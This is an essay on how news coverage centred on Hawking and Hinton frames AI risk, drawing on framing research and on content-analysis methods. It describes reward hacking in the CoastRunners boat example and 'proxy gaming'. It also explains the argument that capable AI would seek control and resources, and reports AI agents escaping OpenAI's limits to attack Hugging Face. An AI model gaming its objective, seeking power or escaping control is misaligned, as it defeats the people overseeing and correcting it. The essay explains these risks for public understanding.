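# How news coverage built around famous scientists shapes public understanding of AI risk and alignment

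## Frames, famous scientists and the meaning of alignment

News reports about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) often lead with a famous scientist. Two of the best known are Stephen Hawking, the Cambridge cosmologist who died in 2018, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI systems, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. Many of these reports also link the warning to a film or a celebrity. Many fail to distinguish harm that people do by using AI from harm that an AI system does while pursuing a goal its makers never intended.

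The first habit, personalization, means telling a story through an individual rather than through institutions, evidence or causes. It may draw readers to a subject they would otherwise skip, or it may leave them knowing a lot about the scientist and little about the danger. A film or a celebrity makes the subject entertaining but may not make it clearer. Readers who cannot tell the two dangers apart may support measures against the wrong one. Judging these effects requires a few concepts from communication research and one from AI research, alignment.

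### What a frame does

In *Framing*, the standard account, the communication scholar Robert Entman (1993) wrote that to frame is "to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A frame can define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Entman's example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news, which presented civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the moral wrong and US support for the other side as the remedy.

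One sentence can do all four jobs, as in this invented example: "Reckless companies are racing to build machines that nobody can switch off, and governments must halt them." The problem is machines that nobody can switch off, the cause is a race between companies, the moral judgement is "reckless", and the remedy is a government halt. A second invented sentence has a different problem, culprit and remedy: "Criminals are turning chatbots into weapons, and the police need new powers to catch them." An editor could still file both under "AI risk".

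A frame need not serve all four functions, and warnings from famous people often serve only one. An invented headline such as "AI could end humanity, top physicist warns" only defines a problem. Readers have to find the cause and the remedy elsewhere, perhaps lower in the article or in memory. Entman used the term schemata for the stored clusters of ideas that guide how people take in new information, and many readers' closest schema for AI risk may well come from films.

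What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. Entman noted that before the 1991 Gulf War, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war likely later. The frame left out negotiation, so few people supported it and politicians felt no pressure to discuss it.

Entman also warned that finding a frame in an article does not establish that the frame influenced anyone, because salience depends on the reader as well as the text. This caution applies to much research on AI news. Researchers can use content analysis, the systematic coding of a sample of texts by written rules, to count how often reports blame companies or criminals. To learn how readers interpreted those reports, they need an experiment or a survey that follows the same people over time.

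### Whether people think about a risk, and how

Framing is easy to confuse with agenda-setting, the tendency of audiences to treat an issue as important when the media cover it heavily. *Framing, Agenda Setting, and Priming* (Scheufele and Tewksbury, 2007) distinguishes agenda-setting, which concerns whether people think about an issue, from framing, which concerns how they think about it. A week of front-page stories about a scientist's warning could make AI rank higher among the public's worries without teaching anybody how the harm would come about.

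Agenda-setting and framing probably work through different mental processes. Agenda-setting makes a subject easier to recall, while framing connects it to something else. For instance, a story might link tax policy to unemployment, and readers who accept the link will then judge taxes by their effect on jobs. Scheufele and Tewksbury suggested that exposure alone may be enough for agenda-setting, but that framing is more likely to need some attention from the reader. This was partly speculation, and the experiment they cited gave it mixed support.

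They also pointed out that a frame fails if it relies on a concept that readers don't have and the story doesn't explain. This is a problem for alignment because most people are familiar with the idea of a criminal with a dangerous tool, but far fewer are familiar with the idea of a machine that does harm by following its training too well. A report that uses the word "misaligned" without explaining it has probably given its readers no way to understand the problem.

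A framing effect occurs when the way a story presents a matter changes what its audience thinks. The clearest demonstrations use equivalence frames, which give the same facts in different words. In the best-known example, which Entman recounts, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. When they were described in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose the same certain option, now worded as 400 people dying. The AI counterpart would be "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe" against "a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe".

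Emphasis frames draw readers' attention to different considerations. In Entman's example, a majority of survey respondents supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. The two groups of respondents received different reasons, rather than the same information in different words.

Some researchers think that emphasis effects should not count as framing. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016), in *The End of Framing as we Know it*, argued that Entman's definition is "too loose to have practical value", because almost any difference between two messages would then count as a difference in framing. If an article stressing one set of facts moves opinion more than an article stressing another, its facts may just have been more persuasive. The case for the looser definition is that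 real news rarely offers logically identical versions of a story, and scholars in the sociological tradition adopted it partly because equivalence experiments seemed remote from ordinary life.

The looser definition is hard to avoid for AI news, since an article built around Hinton and one built around a government report differ in content from the first line. But the criticism still applies, so any experiment that compares two such articles needs a close look at what else differed between them.

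### People in the news, and who gets the blame

Shanto Iyengar, a co-author of that critique, had earlier done some of the best-known work on emphasis frames. It compared episodic frames, which present a social problem through a particular case or event, with thematic frames, which present it through general evidence and context. *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) reports his experiments on crime, terrorism, poverty, unemployment, racial inequality and the Iran-Contra affair. In the poverty experiments, some viewers saw television news about an individual or family in hardship, while others saw reports from which Iyengar had cut every shot of a poor person.

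According to Springer and Harwood's (2023) summary of the results, viewers of thematic reports tended to hold society responsible, pointing to failed government programmes, the political climate or the state of the economy. Viewers of reports about particular poor people were more likely to blame the poor. In *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, Iyengar (1996) concluded that television relies so heavily on episodic reports that it hides the link between national problems and what political leaders do or fail to do.

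The finding surprised people at the time because journalists and politicians had assumed the reverse. Ronald Reagan complained about networks interviewing "some fellow out in South Succotash" who had lost his job, because he expected viewers to blame the president. *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News* (Ostfeld and Mutz, 2014) retells the story and lists three weaknesses in the experiments. Iyengar took his clips from real broadcasts, so the episodic and thematic versions differed in many ways besides whether they featured a person. The results also varied considerably between comparisons. The last step of the argument, that blaming individuals leads viewers to hold politicians less responsible, rested mainly on correlations.

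In their own experiment, a national sample of White Americans read a story about immigration policy in which only the portrayal of the victims varied. Naming specific victims made readers more supportive of policies to help them if the victims closely resembled the reader, and less supportive if they did not.

In a Dutch study, *Political news with a personal touch*, Boukes et al. (2015) found that television news with a human-interest frame led viewers to hold the government more responsible, the opposite of Iyengar's pattern, and that this in turn lowered support for spending cuts. Another Dutch study, *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility* (Boukes, 2022), linked a large content analysis to a panel survey of 3,270 people about the economic crisis of 2009 to 2015. Exposure to episodic news lowered the blame people put on individual citizens and on politicians,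 while thematic news raised the blame they put on politicians. Both effects on blame for politicians appeared mainly among people with right-wing economic views.

So it would be rash to conclude that a story about one person makes readers blame individuals, and such a story may even help them learn. In *Framed for You* (2026), an experiment with 395 people, readers of an episodic article about the impact of climate change in Africa had more thoughts on the subject than readers of a thematic one. They also recalled more facts, although that result depended partly on how the researchers measured recall.

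None of these studies covers news much like a report on Hawking or Hinton. The individuals in Iyengar's stories were experiencing the problem themselves, as a poor family or an unemployed worker, whereas the scientist in an AI story is warning about it. Human extinction has no victims yet for a reporter to interview, so the story features the scientist instead of the usual case study. Research on poverty news cannot settle whether readers then hold the scientist, companies, or nobody responsible.

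### How a scientist becomes a symbol

In *The Celebrity Scientists* (2010), Declan Fahy, who studies science journalism, examined how the media portrayed Hawking, Richard Dawkins, Susan Greenfield and James Lovelock. In Fahy's account, coverage of a celebrity scientist merges private life with public work, publishers and broadcasters market the scientist's image, and the scientist comes to embody abstract ideas, above all truth and reason. Hawking's persona was the "disembodied genius". According to The Eagle's *SOC professor merges celebrity and science in new book* (2015), Fahy later profiled eight internationally known scientists, including Neil deGrasse Tyson and Steven Pinker.

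Coverage of Hawking's seventieth birthday, in January 2012, is a good example of the merging. He had told New Scientist about the evidence for the rapid expansion of the early universe and about his biggest scientific blunder. But as Fahy recounted in the Columbia Journalism Review, CBS News, The Guardian, The Telegraph and The Huffington Post all led with his answer to a question about what he thought about most during the day, which was women, "a complete mystery". Fahy did not treat Hawking as a victim of this, since Hawking and his publishers understood publicity well and helped to build the persona.

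This kind of fame can differ greatly from a scientist's standing among peers. In 1999 Physics World asked about 130 physicists to name the five researchers who had contributed most to their field. Einstein got 119 votes, Richard Feynman 23, Paul Dirac 22 and Hawking one. The poll compared Hawking, then still alive, with physicists from all of history, so a single vote does not make him a minor figure. But the result suggests that his public image as a "super-physicist" did not come from physicists' opinion.

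The gap matters because audiences use a scientist's name as a source cue, which is information about who is making a claim that helps them judge it. A reader who meets Hawking as the embodiment of reason cannot easily tell from his name that he studied black holes and the early universe, not AI. Hinton's name is a better guide because he spent his career on neural networks, but expertise in building such systems is not quite the same as expertise in forecasting their effects on society.

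There is still a respectable case for putting a human face on an issue, and Fahy has made it himself. Claire O'Connell, who interviewed him, reported in *Adding celebrity to the equation* that he thought a human face was necessary for communicating issues effectively, though he also observed that people increasingly see issues "through the prism of personality". Famous people also supply a news hook, the event, person or release that gives an editor a reason to run a story now.

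In "Science, Celebrities, and Public Engagement", a 2016 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, Fahy and Timothy Caulfield found that celebrity had mixed effects. After the television presenter Katie Couric underwent a colonoscopy on air in 2000, colonoscopies per doctor in one study rose from 15 a month to 18 and stayed higher for nine months. When Angelina Jolie disclosed her genetic test and preventive surgery for breast cancer, awareness and information-seeking went up, but one study found no improvement in understanding. Jolie's case involved genetics and individual risk, which are harder to convey than the simple act Couric was promoting, and AI risk looks much more like Jolie's case.

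### Alignment, and why misuse is a different problem

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned.

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race round a course. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make the actions that raised the score more likely. The researchers wanted it to win races, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered in circles to knock them over repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way. The program never finished the race, but it scored on average about 20 percent higher than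 human players.

The learning procedure worked as designed and raised the score, but the score was an imperfect measure of what the researchers wanted. The program was not malicious, and nobody with bad intentions had taken control of it. Chatbot developers face a version of the same problem when they train on human ratings, because a rater who cannot spot an error may reward a convincing wrong answer as highly as a right one.

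The researchers could see the boat going wrong on the screen and start again. The larger worry is about systems that act in the world, do work that people cannot easily check, and have learned goals that correction would frustrate. That could lead to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. How likely this is remains seriously disputed, but the boat is a real example of the first step in the argument.

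Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm, such as having a chatbot write fraudulent emails or asking it for help with a biological weapon. The problem is the user's intent, since the system may do exactly what the user wants.

Misuse and misalignment need different remedies because they have different causes. Against misuse, a government can prosecute offenders, and a developer can restrict access, train the system to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious accounts. None of these measures would have helped with the boat, because its only users were the well-meaning people who trained it. Misalignment calls for better ways of specifying goals, tests for cases where a system scores well without producing the intended result, tools for examining what a system has learned, and a reliable way to shut it down. Solving misalignment would not stop the fraudster, and it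 might give him a more reliable tool.

The two dangers overlap somewhat. A person could deliberately set a system on a course that nobody can later reverse, and holding back a powerful model until its developers have tested it guards against both dangers. Some harms, such as job losses, need not involve either. Existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects, describes an outcome rather than a cause. A pandemic engineered with AI's help and a misaligned system beyond anyone's control could both lead to that outcome, but they call for different precautions.

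### Four tests of whether coverage helps

Coverage can make people more aware of AI risk, or more worried about it, without improving their reasoning, as the Jolie case suggests. A stricter standard asks four things about a reader who has finished the article:

1. Does the reader know the mechanism by which the harm would come about?
2. Does the reader hold a probability in line with the evidence?
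3. Can the reader tell the different risks apart?
4. Does the reader match the remedy to the cause?

Understanding the mechanism of misalignment means understanding roughly what the boat did. A reader who thinks the danger is that machines will wake up and hate us has not understood that mechanism, however alarmed they are.

Probability is the hardest of the four to apply. Extinction has no track record from which to calculate a rate, and researchers' estimates differ enormously, so no single number is the right answer. The test can still identify readers who are certain of doom or safety, or who mistake a famous scientist's personal estimate for the settled view of a field.

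It is simpler to check whether people can tell the risks apart. A researcher could describe the fraudster and the boat, then ask in which case the system did what its user wanted. To check whether people match remedies to causes, the researcher could ask which measures would help in each case. Longer prison sentences for hackers would be a sensible answer for the fraudster but a wrong one for the boat.

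People can support a reasonable remedy for misalignment without understanding the problem. Someone who knows about AI risk only from a film about killer robots may favour a reliable off switch but be quite wrong about why it is needed. A survey that measured only support for the switch would classify that person as well informed.

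## How famous warnings about AI were reported, 2014 to 2026

Anyone can check a report of a famous warning against what the person said or signed, provided the original survives. Five episodes between 2014 and 2026 allow that comparison, some much better than others. Because they are among the best-known warnings about AI, they are a poor guide to ordinary coverage or to how often reporters make a particular mistake. They also provide no evidence about what readers learned. But when a report gives no mechanism for the danger, readers can use the original to tell whether the reporter dropped it or the warning never had one.

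### Hawking, 2014 and 2015

In May 2014 the Independent, a British newspaper, published an article about AI by Stephen Hawking, the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, was the only one of the four whose field was AI. In the headline, the newspaper named only Hawking, mentioned *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, and asked whether "we" were taking AI seriously enough. It credited "a group of leading scientists" only in the line underneath.

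The Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) listed the same article as "Transcending Complacency on Superintelligence Machines", a title that keeps the pun on the film and leaves out Hawking's name. Three of the four authors were advisers to CSER. They named it in the article as one of the few places doing serious research on the problem, and the author notes at the end did not mention these advisory roles.

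The authors had mentioned the film themselves, to warn that it made the subject too easy to dismiss as science fiction. They also distinguished two dangers that later coverage often merged. In the short term, they argued, the impact of AI depends on "who controls it", and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all". They worried about autonomous weapons in the near term and economic upheaval in the medium term. For the long term, they described machines that repeatedly improve their own design until they can outsmart financial markets and manipulate political leaders. But they never explained why such a machine would act against people's interests.

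That December, the BBC interviewed Hawking about a new Intel system that helped him speak, with software that learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. A question about this technology prompted the warning, which the BBC reported under the headline *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. Hawking had said that "full artificial intelligence" could do so, and that the primitive forms developed so far had been very useful. Because the headline leaves out "full", a warning about machines that match or surpass people reads like a warning about AI in general, including the software that helped him speak.

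Hawking's explanation was that such an AI would redesign itself ever faster, and that humans, held back by slow biological evolution, could not compete. This addresses how fast the machine would improve but leaves out its goals. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time" but conceded that a machine cleverer than us might conceivably destroy us. The report then covered jobs, terrorists' use of the internet and Hawking's fondness for his robotic voice.

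In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found, published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. Dozens of researchers signed it, but ITPro's headline was *Stephen Hawking signs open letter against AI "pitfalls"*, and the line below named Elon Musk. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) attacked CNET and the BBC for making a mild document sound like a doomsday warning, and reporters for repeatedly recycling quotes from Hawking and Musk, neither of them an AI researcher.

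Popular Science was right about the letter's tone. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told the magazine that he was not much worried about AI taking over. He was concerned that systems with high-level goals might reach them in ways nobody had expected, which is nearly what happened with the boat in the lagoon. In an article telling readers not to panic, the magazine therefore gave a better description of misalignment than the headlines it criticized. After Musk pledged $10 million for the institute to distribute as research grants, the magazine added that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence.

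In October 2015, Hawking answered written questions on Reddit. A teacher of AI complained that the media presented Hawking's view as a belief in "evil AI", and Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented what people said. Tegmark (2015), in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, reprinted his answers in full. Hawking wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", because a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from their own. He compared such an AI to a person in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without hating ants.

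In another answer, Hawking credited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and added that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its final goal, because both would help it reach that goal.

The Independent reported the answers under an alarming headline saying that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever", but it printed the passage on competence and the ants in full. It left out Omohundro's point about the drive for resources, which is the harder half of the argument. The anthill shows why an indifferent machine might hurt people, but Omohundro's point is needed to explain why a machine with an innocent goal might end up in a position to do so.

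*Stephen Hawking says 'women are the most intriguing mystery' in Reddit AMA* (Feltman, 2015) also quoted Hawking's ant analogy word for word. Its headline mentioned women rather than AI, much as coverage of Hawking's birthday in 2012 had focused on women rather than his physics. Feltman acknowledged that AI was not Hawking's area of expertise, but thought he had "a knack for getting people to listen".

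Two news reports gave general readers a sound account of misalignment because Hawking was the one explaining it. Anyone who read only the headlines would have missed it. The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* makes a similar complaint about stories headlined "Stephen Hawking warns that rise of robots may be disastrous for mankind", typically illustrated with an armed robot. It says they neatly summarize the scenario that AI researchers don't worry about. The institute was complaining partly about its own publicity, since Hawking sat on its scientific advisory board.

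### Hinton leaves Google, May 2023

On 1 May 2023 the New York Times ran the headline "'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead". The article was built around Hinton's resignation, and the reporter, Cade Metz, had interviewed him at home in Toronto. Hinton's immediate concern was a flood of false photos, videos and text, followed by the loss of jobs. Late in the article, Metz turned to the threat to humanity and partly explained how it could arise. AI systems often learn unexpected behaviour from the data they analyse, and this matters more as people let them write and run computer code. Metz also noted that many other experts considered the threat hypothetical.

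The story changed slightly with each retelling. Metz had written that "a part of him" regretted his life's work. The BBC dropped the qualification, and Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, combined the regret with a separate remark about "bad actors". In Bangladesh, the Daily Star's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google* quoted Hinton as telling the Times that AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". Metz had attributed those words to an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and reported that Hinton had not signed it.

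Hinton objected to the suggestion that he had resigned to criticise his employer. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his correction on Twitter, where he said he wanted to discuss the dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. None of these changes is large, but they all move towards a simpler story about a repentant inventor.

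Some of the confusion between misuse and misalignment started with Hinton. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, the reporter asked him to elaborate on the "bad actors". He imagined one like Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to create their own sub-goals, and said the robots might then adopt the sub-goal of getting more power. The harm in this example comes from a goal that nobody gave the robots and that Putin presumably wouldn't want them to have, but it sounds like misuse because it starts with a dictator's decision. Hinton was using an example of misuse to make an argument about misalignment, and the BBC printed it as he gave it.

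Two days after the Times article, Hinton gave a better account of his concern at a conference run by MIT Technology Review. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* identified that concern as the alignment problem and set out his reasoning. Hinton argued that someone will sooner or later give AI systems the ability to form their own sub-goals, which are intermediate aims such as catching a train to get to work. Since having more control helps with other goals, he argued, a capable system will soon find that control is worth seeking. He added that if such systems got "carried away" with it, we would be in trouble. Hinton's fame brought back into print an argument close to the one that Hawking had taken from Omohundro and The Independent had left out.

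The argument reached a larger readership in November 2023, when Rothman (2023) profiled Hinton for the New Yorker in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. The caption to the opening illustration, which people may read even if they don't finish the profile, summarized the argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more control and that nobody knows how to stop an AI from wanting that control.

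Reporters handled Hinton's uncertainty less well. *'We've discovered the secret of immortality* (Hern, 2023) is a Guardian interview from the week he resigned, later republished by Technology Times. It describes a threat that could arrive "without anyone involved acting maliciously at all". Hinton put the critical period five to 20 years away, would not rule out one year or a hundred, and called people confident about any of this "crazy". But the Guardian's headline was his quip about machines being immortal, followed by a promise to explain why the godfather of AI feared for humanity. He told Hern that he was turning down a media request every two minutes.

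### The godfather of AI

The "godfather" label is older than the warning and was first applied to a group. Vanian (2019), in *Eye on A.I.— Celebrating the Godfathers of Deep Learning*, used it for Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who had just shared the Turing Award, computing's equivalent of a Nobel Prize. Deep learning is the training of neural networks with many layers. By 2023 the Times was using the label for Hinton alone, as godfather of AI as a whole. The BBC called Hinton "the godfather" in its first sentence, then introduced Bengio further down as another one. In the same month the Guardian called Jürgen Schmidhuber, who is not one of the three, a "father of AI".

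The label "godfather of AI" at least signals relevant knowledge, but the singular is misleading because it suggests that one man can speak for the field. LeCun, who had as good a claim to the title, publicly dismissed the fear of an AI takeover in 2023. Readers would have learned more about expert opinion from "Godfathers of AI disagree" than from "godfather of AI warns", although the first wording could have made experts seem evenly split if most of the others leaned one way.

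Hinton has been open about using his fame. Before he collected the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, strangers were asking him for selfies, and a flight attendant had announced his presence to the whole plane. According to University of Toronto Mississauga's *As his public stature grows, 'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he expected the prize to help when he talked about AI risk: "It will make people take me more seriously." He was probably right, although a prize for foundational work on neural networks is not evidence that AI will escape human control. In the same interview, he credited Roger Grosse, a much less famous AI safety researcher at Toronto, with convincing him to speak out publicly.

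### Two statements that relied on their signatures

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. There was no event to report besides the release, so the news hook was the list of names. In its headline, The New York Times attributed the warning to "industry leaders".

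That sentence did not say how AI would cause harm, so reporters supplied an explanation. Fortune (2023) quoted the statement in a story about Bengio, alongside his fear of what AI could do in the hands of the military. The story also included his proposed remedy, that governments should keep a register of companies building powerful AI tools.

The BBC's report listed four scenarios from the Center's website: AI as a weapon, misinformation, power concentrated in a few hands, and people becoming as dependent on machines as the humans in the film *Wall-E*. It left out misalignment, which the website's longer list included under the name "proxy gaming", meaning that a system trained on a faulty objective finds ways to satisfy it at people's expense. This was exactly the boat's problem. The format was partly to blame for the omission, because it gave reporters one frightening noun and left the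 explanation to a web page.

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 was far more definite. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Prince Harry and Meghan, the musician will.i.am, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

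The Guardian and the Associated Press both opened their headlines with Harry and Meghan, and both called the demand a ban. Russell had described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but as a requirement for adequate safety measures. His description slightly softens the text, which uses the word "prohibition". The two conditions for lifting the prohibition were the most informative part, but the headlines left them out. The preamble listed fears from economic obsolescence to loss of control and extinction, but did not explain how any of them would come about.

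Bannon and Rice both signed, which is some evidence that worry about AI crosses party lines. The editors who led with the duke's signature chose the name most readers would recognise, but it was the least informative one, because it is no evidence about whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

### Autumn 2026

Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios on 9 September that Senator Bernie Sanders would hold a bipartisan briefing on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. This time the coverage began with a politician, and the scientists appeared in follow-up stories. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, listed Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra had investigated a recent incident in which AI agents escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so she could describe an actual, though temporary, loss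 of control.

The summary of Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* (2026) singled out Hinton as the Nobel laureate who had quit Google to warn people. More than three years after he resigned, the resignation was still his main credential. After the briefing on 16 September, Fourlis (2026) reported in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, for the Greek edition of HuffPost, that the "godfather of AI" gave the world "one year perhaps" to set limits. The senators had met in private and Hinton spoke on his way out, so nobody outside the room can compare that headline with what the senators heard. A deadline is easy to repeat, and it can be reported without explaining what the limits are for.

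A week later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed Hinton's predictions on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast. "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions," he said. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, covered the exchange for The Next Web. Huang objected in particular to Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, which he called "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk. He said nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of crashing.

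Huang had also told Klein that AI laboratories should not release systems they lack control over. The two men agreed more about what companies should do than a story about their feud would suggest, and that remark would have been more useful than the insult to a reader interested in remedies.

On the day of the Guardian interview, Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international body to set containment standards for AI models capable of hacking and to record containment failures. This was the most specific remedy proposed in any of the five episodes, and it addressed a danger that had already materialised at Hugging Face. Constantin mentioned it in the article's opening lines, but the headline featured Hinton's phrase about "alien beings" and his answer to Huang instead of the proposal he had signed. Hawking and his co-authors had already used an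 alien comparison in 2014, when they likened AI to a message from a superior civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades.

By 4 November, the warning was again being reported without an explanation of how the harm would happen. TechRadar's *'It might be that we would have been better off'* introduced Hinton's concerns as the risk that AI "could be used to" shut down financial systems or cause massive power cuts. The phrase implies misuse but leaves the user unidentified.

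### Whether a warning falls with the forecaster

A well-known example supports Huang's complaint. At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now", because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or possibly ten. Hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and the New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had 55 percent more of them than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

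If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, they would have been short of doctors. Software did become good at reading scans, as he expected, but he misjudged what would follow for a profession that does more than read scans. His mistake supports a criticism in the newsletter Disconnect, which argued after his Nobel Prize that excelling at building AI models does not make somebody the right person to consult about their effects on society. The same piece insisted that chatbots only appear to be intelligent, a claim that has held up less well. Hinton partly agrees with the point about expertise. He had told the BBC in 2023 that he was an expert on the science and not on policy.

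Journalists who build a story on Hinton's record have little reason to complain when Huang attacks that record. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, the host asked Rothman why Hinton mattered so much. Rothman answered that Hinton had believed in neural networks when almost nobody else did and had "ultimately been proven right". If Hinton's record is a reason to heed him on extinction, his mistaken prediction about radiologists counts against doing so.

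Huang's "all" is false, because Hinton's bet on neural networks was a prediction, and a very good one. Hinton has also been wrong in the less alarming direction. Until shortly before he left Google, he thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, an estimate he now considers far too slow. He also told the Guardian that a few years earlier people had dismissed rogue agents talking to one another as science fiction, and that "it's all happened".

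The bus comparison is a weaker answer. Huang had asked where the 10 percent came from, which is a reasonable question. The comparison shows only that a 10 percent risk would justify caution, which he had not denied. Hinton could have said that the case for precautions does not depend on the exact figure. The Future of Life Institute makes this argument with house insurance, which people buy because a fire is possible, without proof that one is likely.

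The argument about sub-goals does not depend on Hinton's record. Omohundro set it out years before Hinton took it up, and readers can check its steps without knowing who proposed them. When a report leaves out the mechanism, readers can judge only Hinton himself, and a rival can answer the warning by attacking him. Readers do have to take forecasts with dates largely on trust, so it is reasonable to discount Hinton's "one year perhaps" given how sure he was about the radiologists.

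## What studies of climate, vaccine and nuclear news found

To find out how often reporters leave out the mechanism behind a warning or put a celebrity in the headline, researchers have to count cases in a fair sample of ordinary coverage rather than rely on a handful of famous warnings. They were doing this for nuclear power, climate change and vaccines long before AI was regularly in the news. Their counts are useful here because many of the same newsroom habits were at work, but they are easy to over-interpret without some idea of how the counting is done.

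### How a content analysis works

Researchers begin by choosing outlets, dates and a search term. They collect every matching article and, if there are too many to read, take a random sample or every sixth one. Each choice limits what the study covers. A search for "artificial intelligence" in four national newspapers will miss television, local papers and articles that mention chatbots without using that term.

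Researchers then write a codebook, the rules for classifying each article. "Does the article explain how AI would cause the harm?" is a better rule than "Is this article alarmist?" because everyone has their own idea of alarmism. Coders still need to know whether "machines could outsmart us" counts as an explanation. A good codebook includes definitions and examples for such cases, and researchers usually revise it after a trial run.

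At least two people then code the same articles separately. If they often disagree, the final percentages depend partly on who did the coding. Suppose two coders apply the question about harm to 100 articles. Both answer yes for 40 and no for 45, and they split on the other 15. They agree on 85 percent, which is less impressive given that two people tossing coins would agree on about half.

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure devised by the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, allows for this luck:

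alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The observed disagreement is 15 out of 100, or 0.150. The expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the pool of all 200 differ. The pool has 95 yes answers, 80 from the 40 articles with two yeses and 15 from the split articles, and 105 no answers. The expected disagreement is therefore 2 × 95 × 105 ÷ (200 × 199), or 0.501, and alpha is 1 − 0.150/0.501, about 0.70.

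An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff usually advises relying on figures of 0.80 or more and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80, so the agreement between these two coders is barely high enough.

Chance agreement matters most when a feature is rare. If both coders answer no for 90 articles and split on the other 10, they agree 90 percent of the time but never agree that an article has the feature, and alpha is slightly below zero.

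A high alpha shows that the coders applied the rules consistently. The rules may still measure the wrong thing.

### Two sides of the climate story

The best-known study of climate news, *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004), examined false balance, which means giving two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion is lopsided. It analysed a sample of 636 news articles from the 3,543 found by searching for "global warming" in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, from 1988 to 2002. These counts exclude opinion pieces and letters.

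Of these, 340 dealt with whether human activity was warming the planet. In 179 of them, or 53 percent, the view that humans were contributing got roughly as much attention as the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 120 gave both views but stressed the human contribution, an approach the authors considered closest to the science. Only 20 presented the human contribution alone, and 21 stressed doubts about it.

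To test the codebook, the authors each coded a trial set independently. They reported 93 percent agreement but no alpha. If the trial articles had the same mix of categories as the final sample, the coders would have disagreed about 59 percent of the time by chance. In that case, 93 percent agreement would mean an alpha of about 0.88, so reliability is probably not the study's weak point.

A better objection is that the scientific evidence changed over the period, but the standard for judging articles did not. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses the research, said in 1990 that the observed warming might still be natural variability. It first reported a "discernible" human influence in its second assessment, in 1995. A balanced article from 1991 was therefore less misleading than the same article would have been in 2001.

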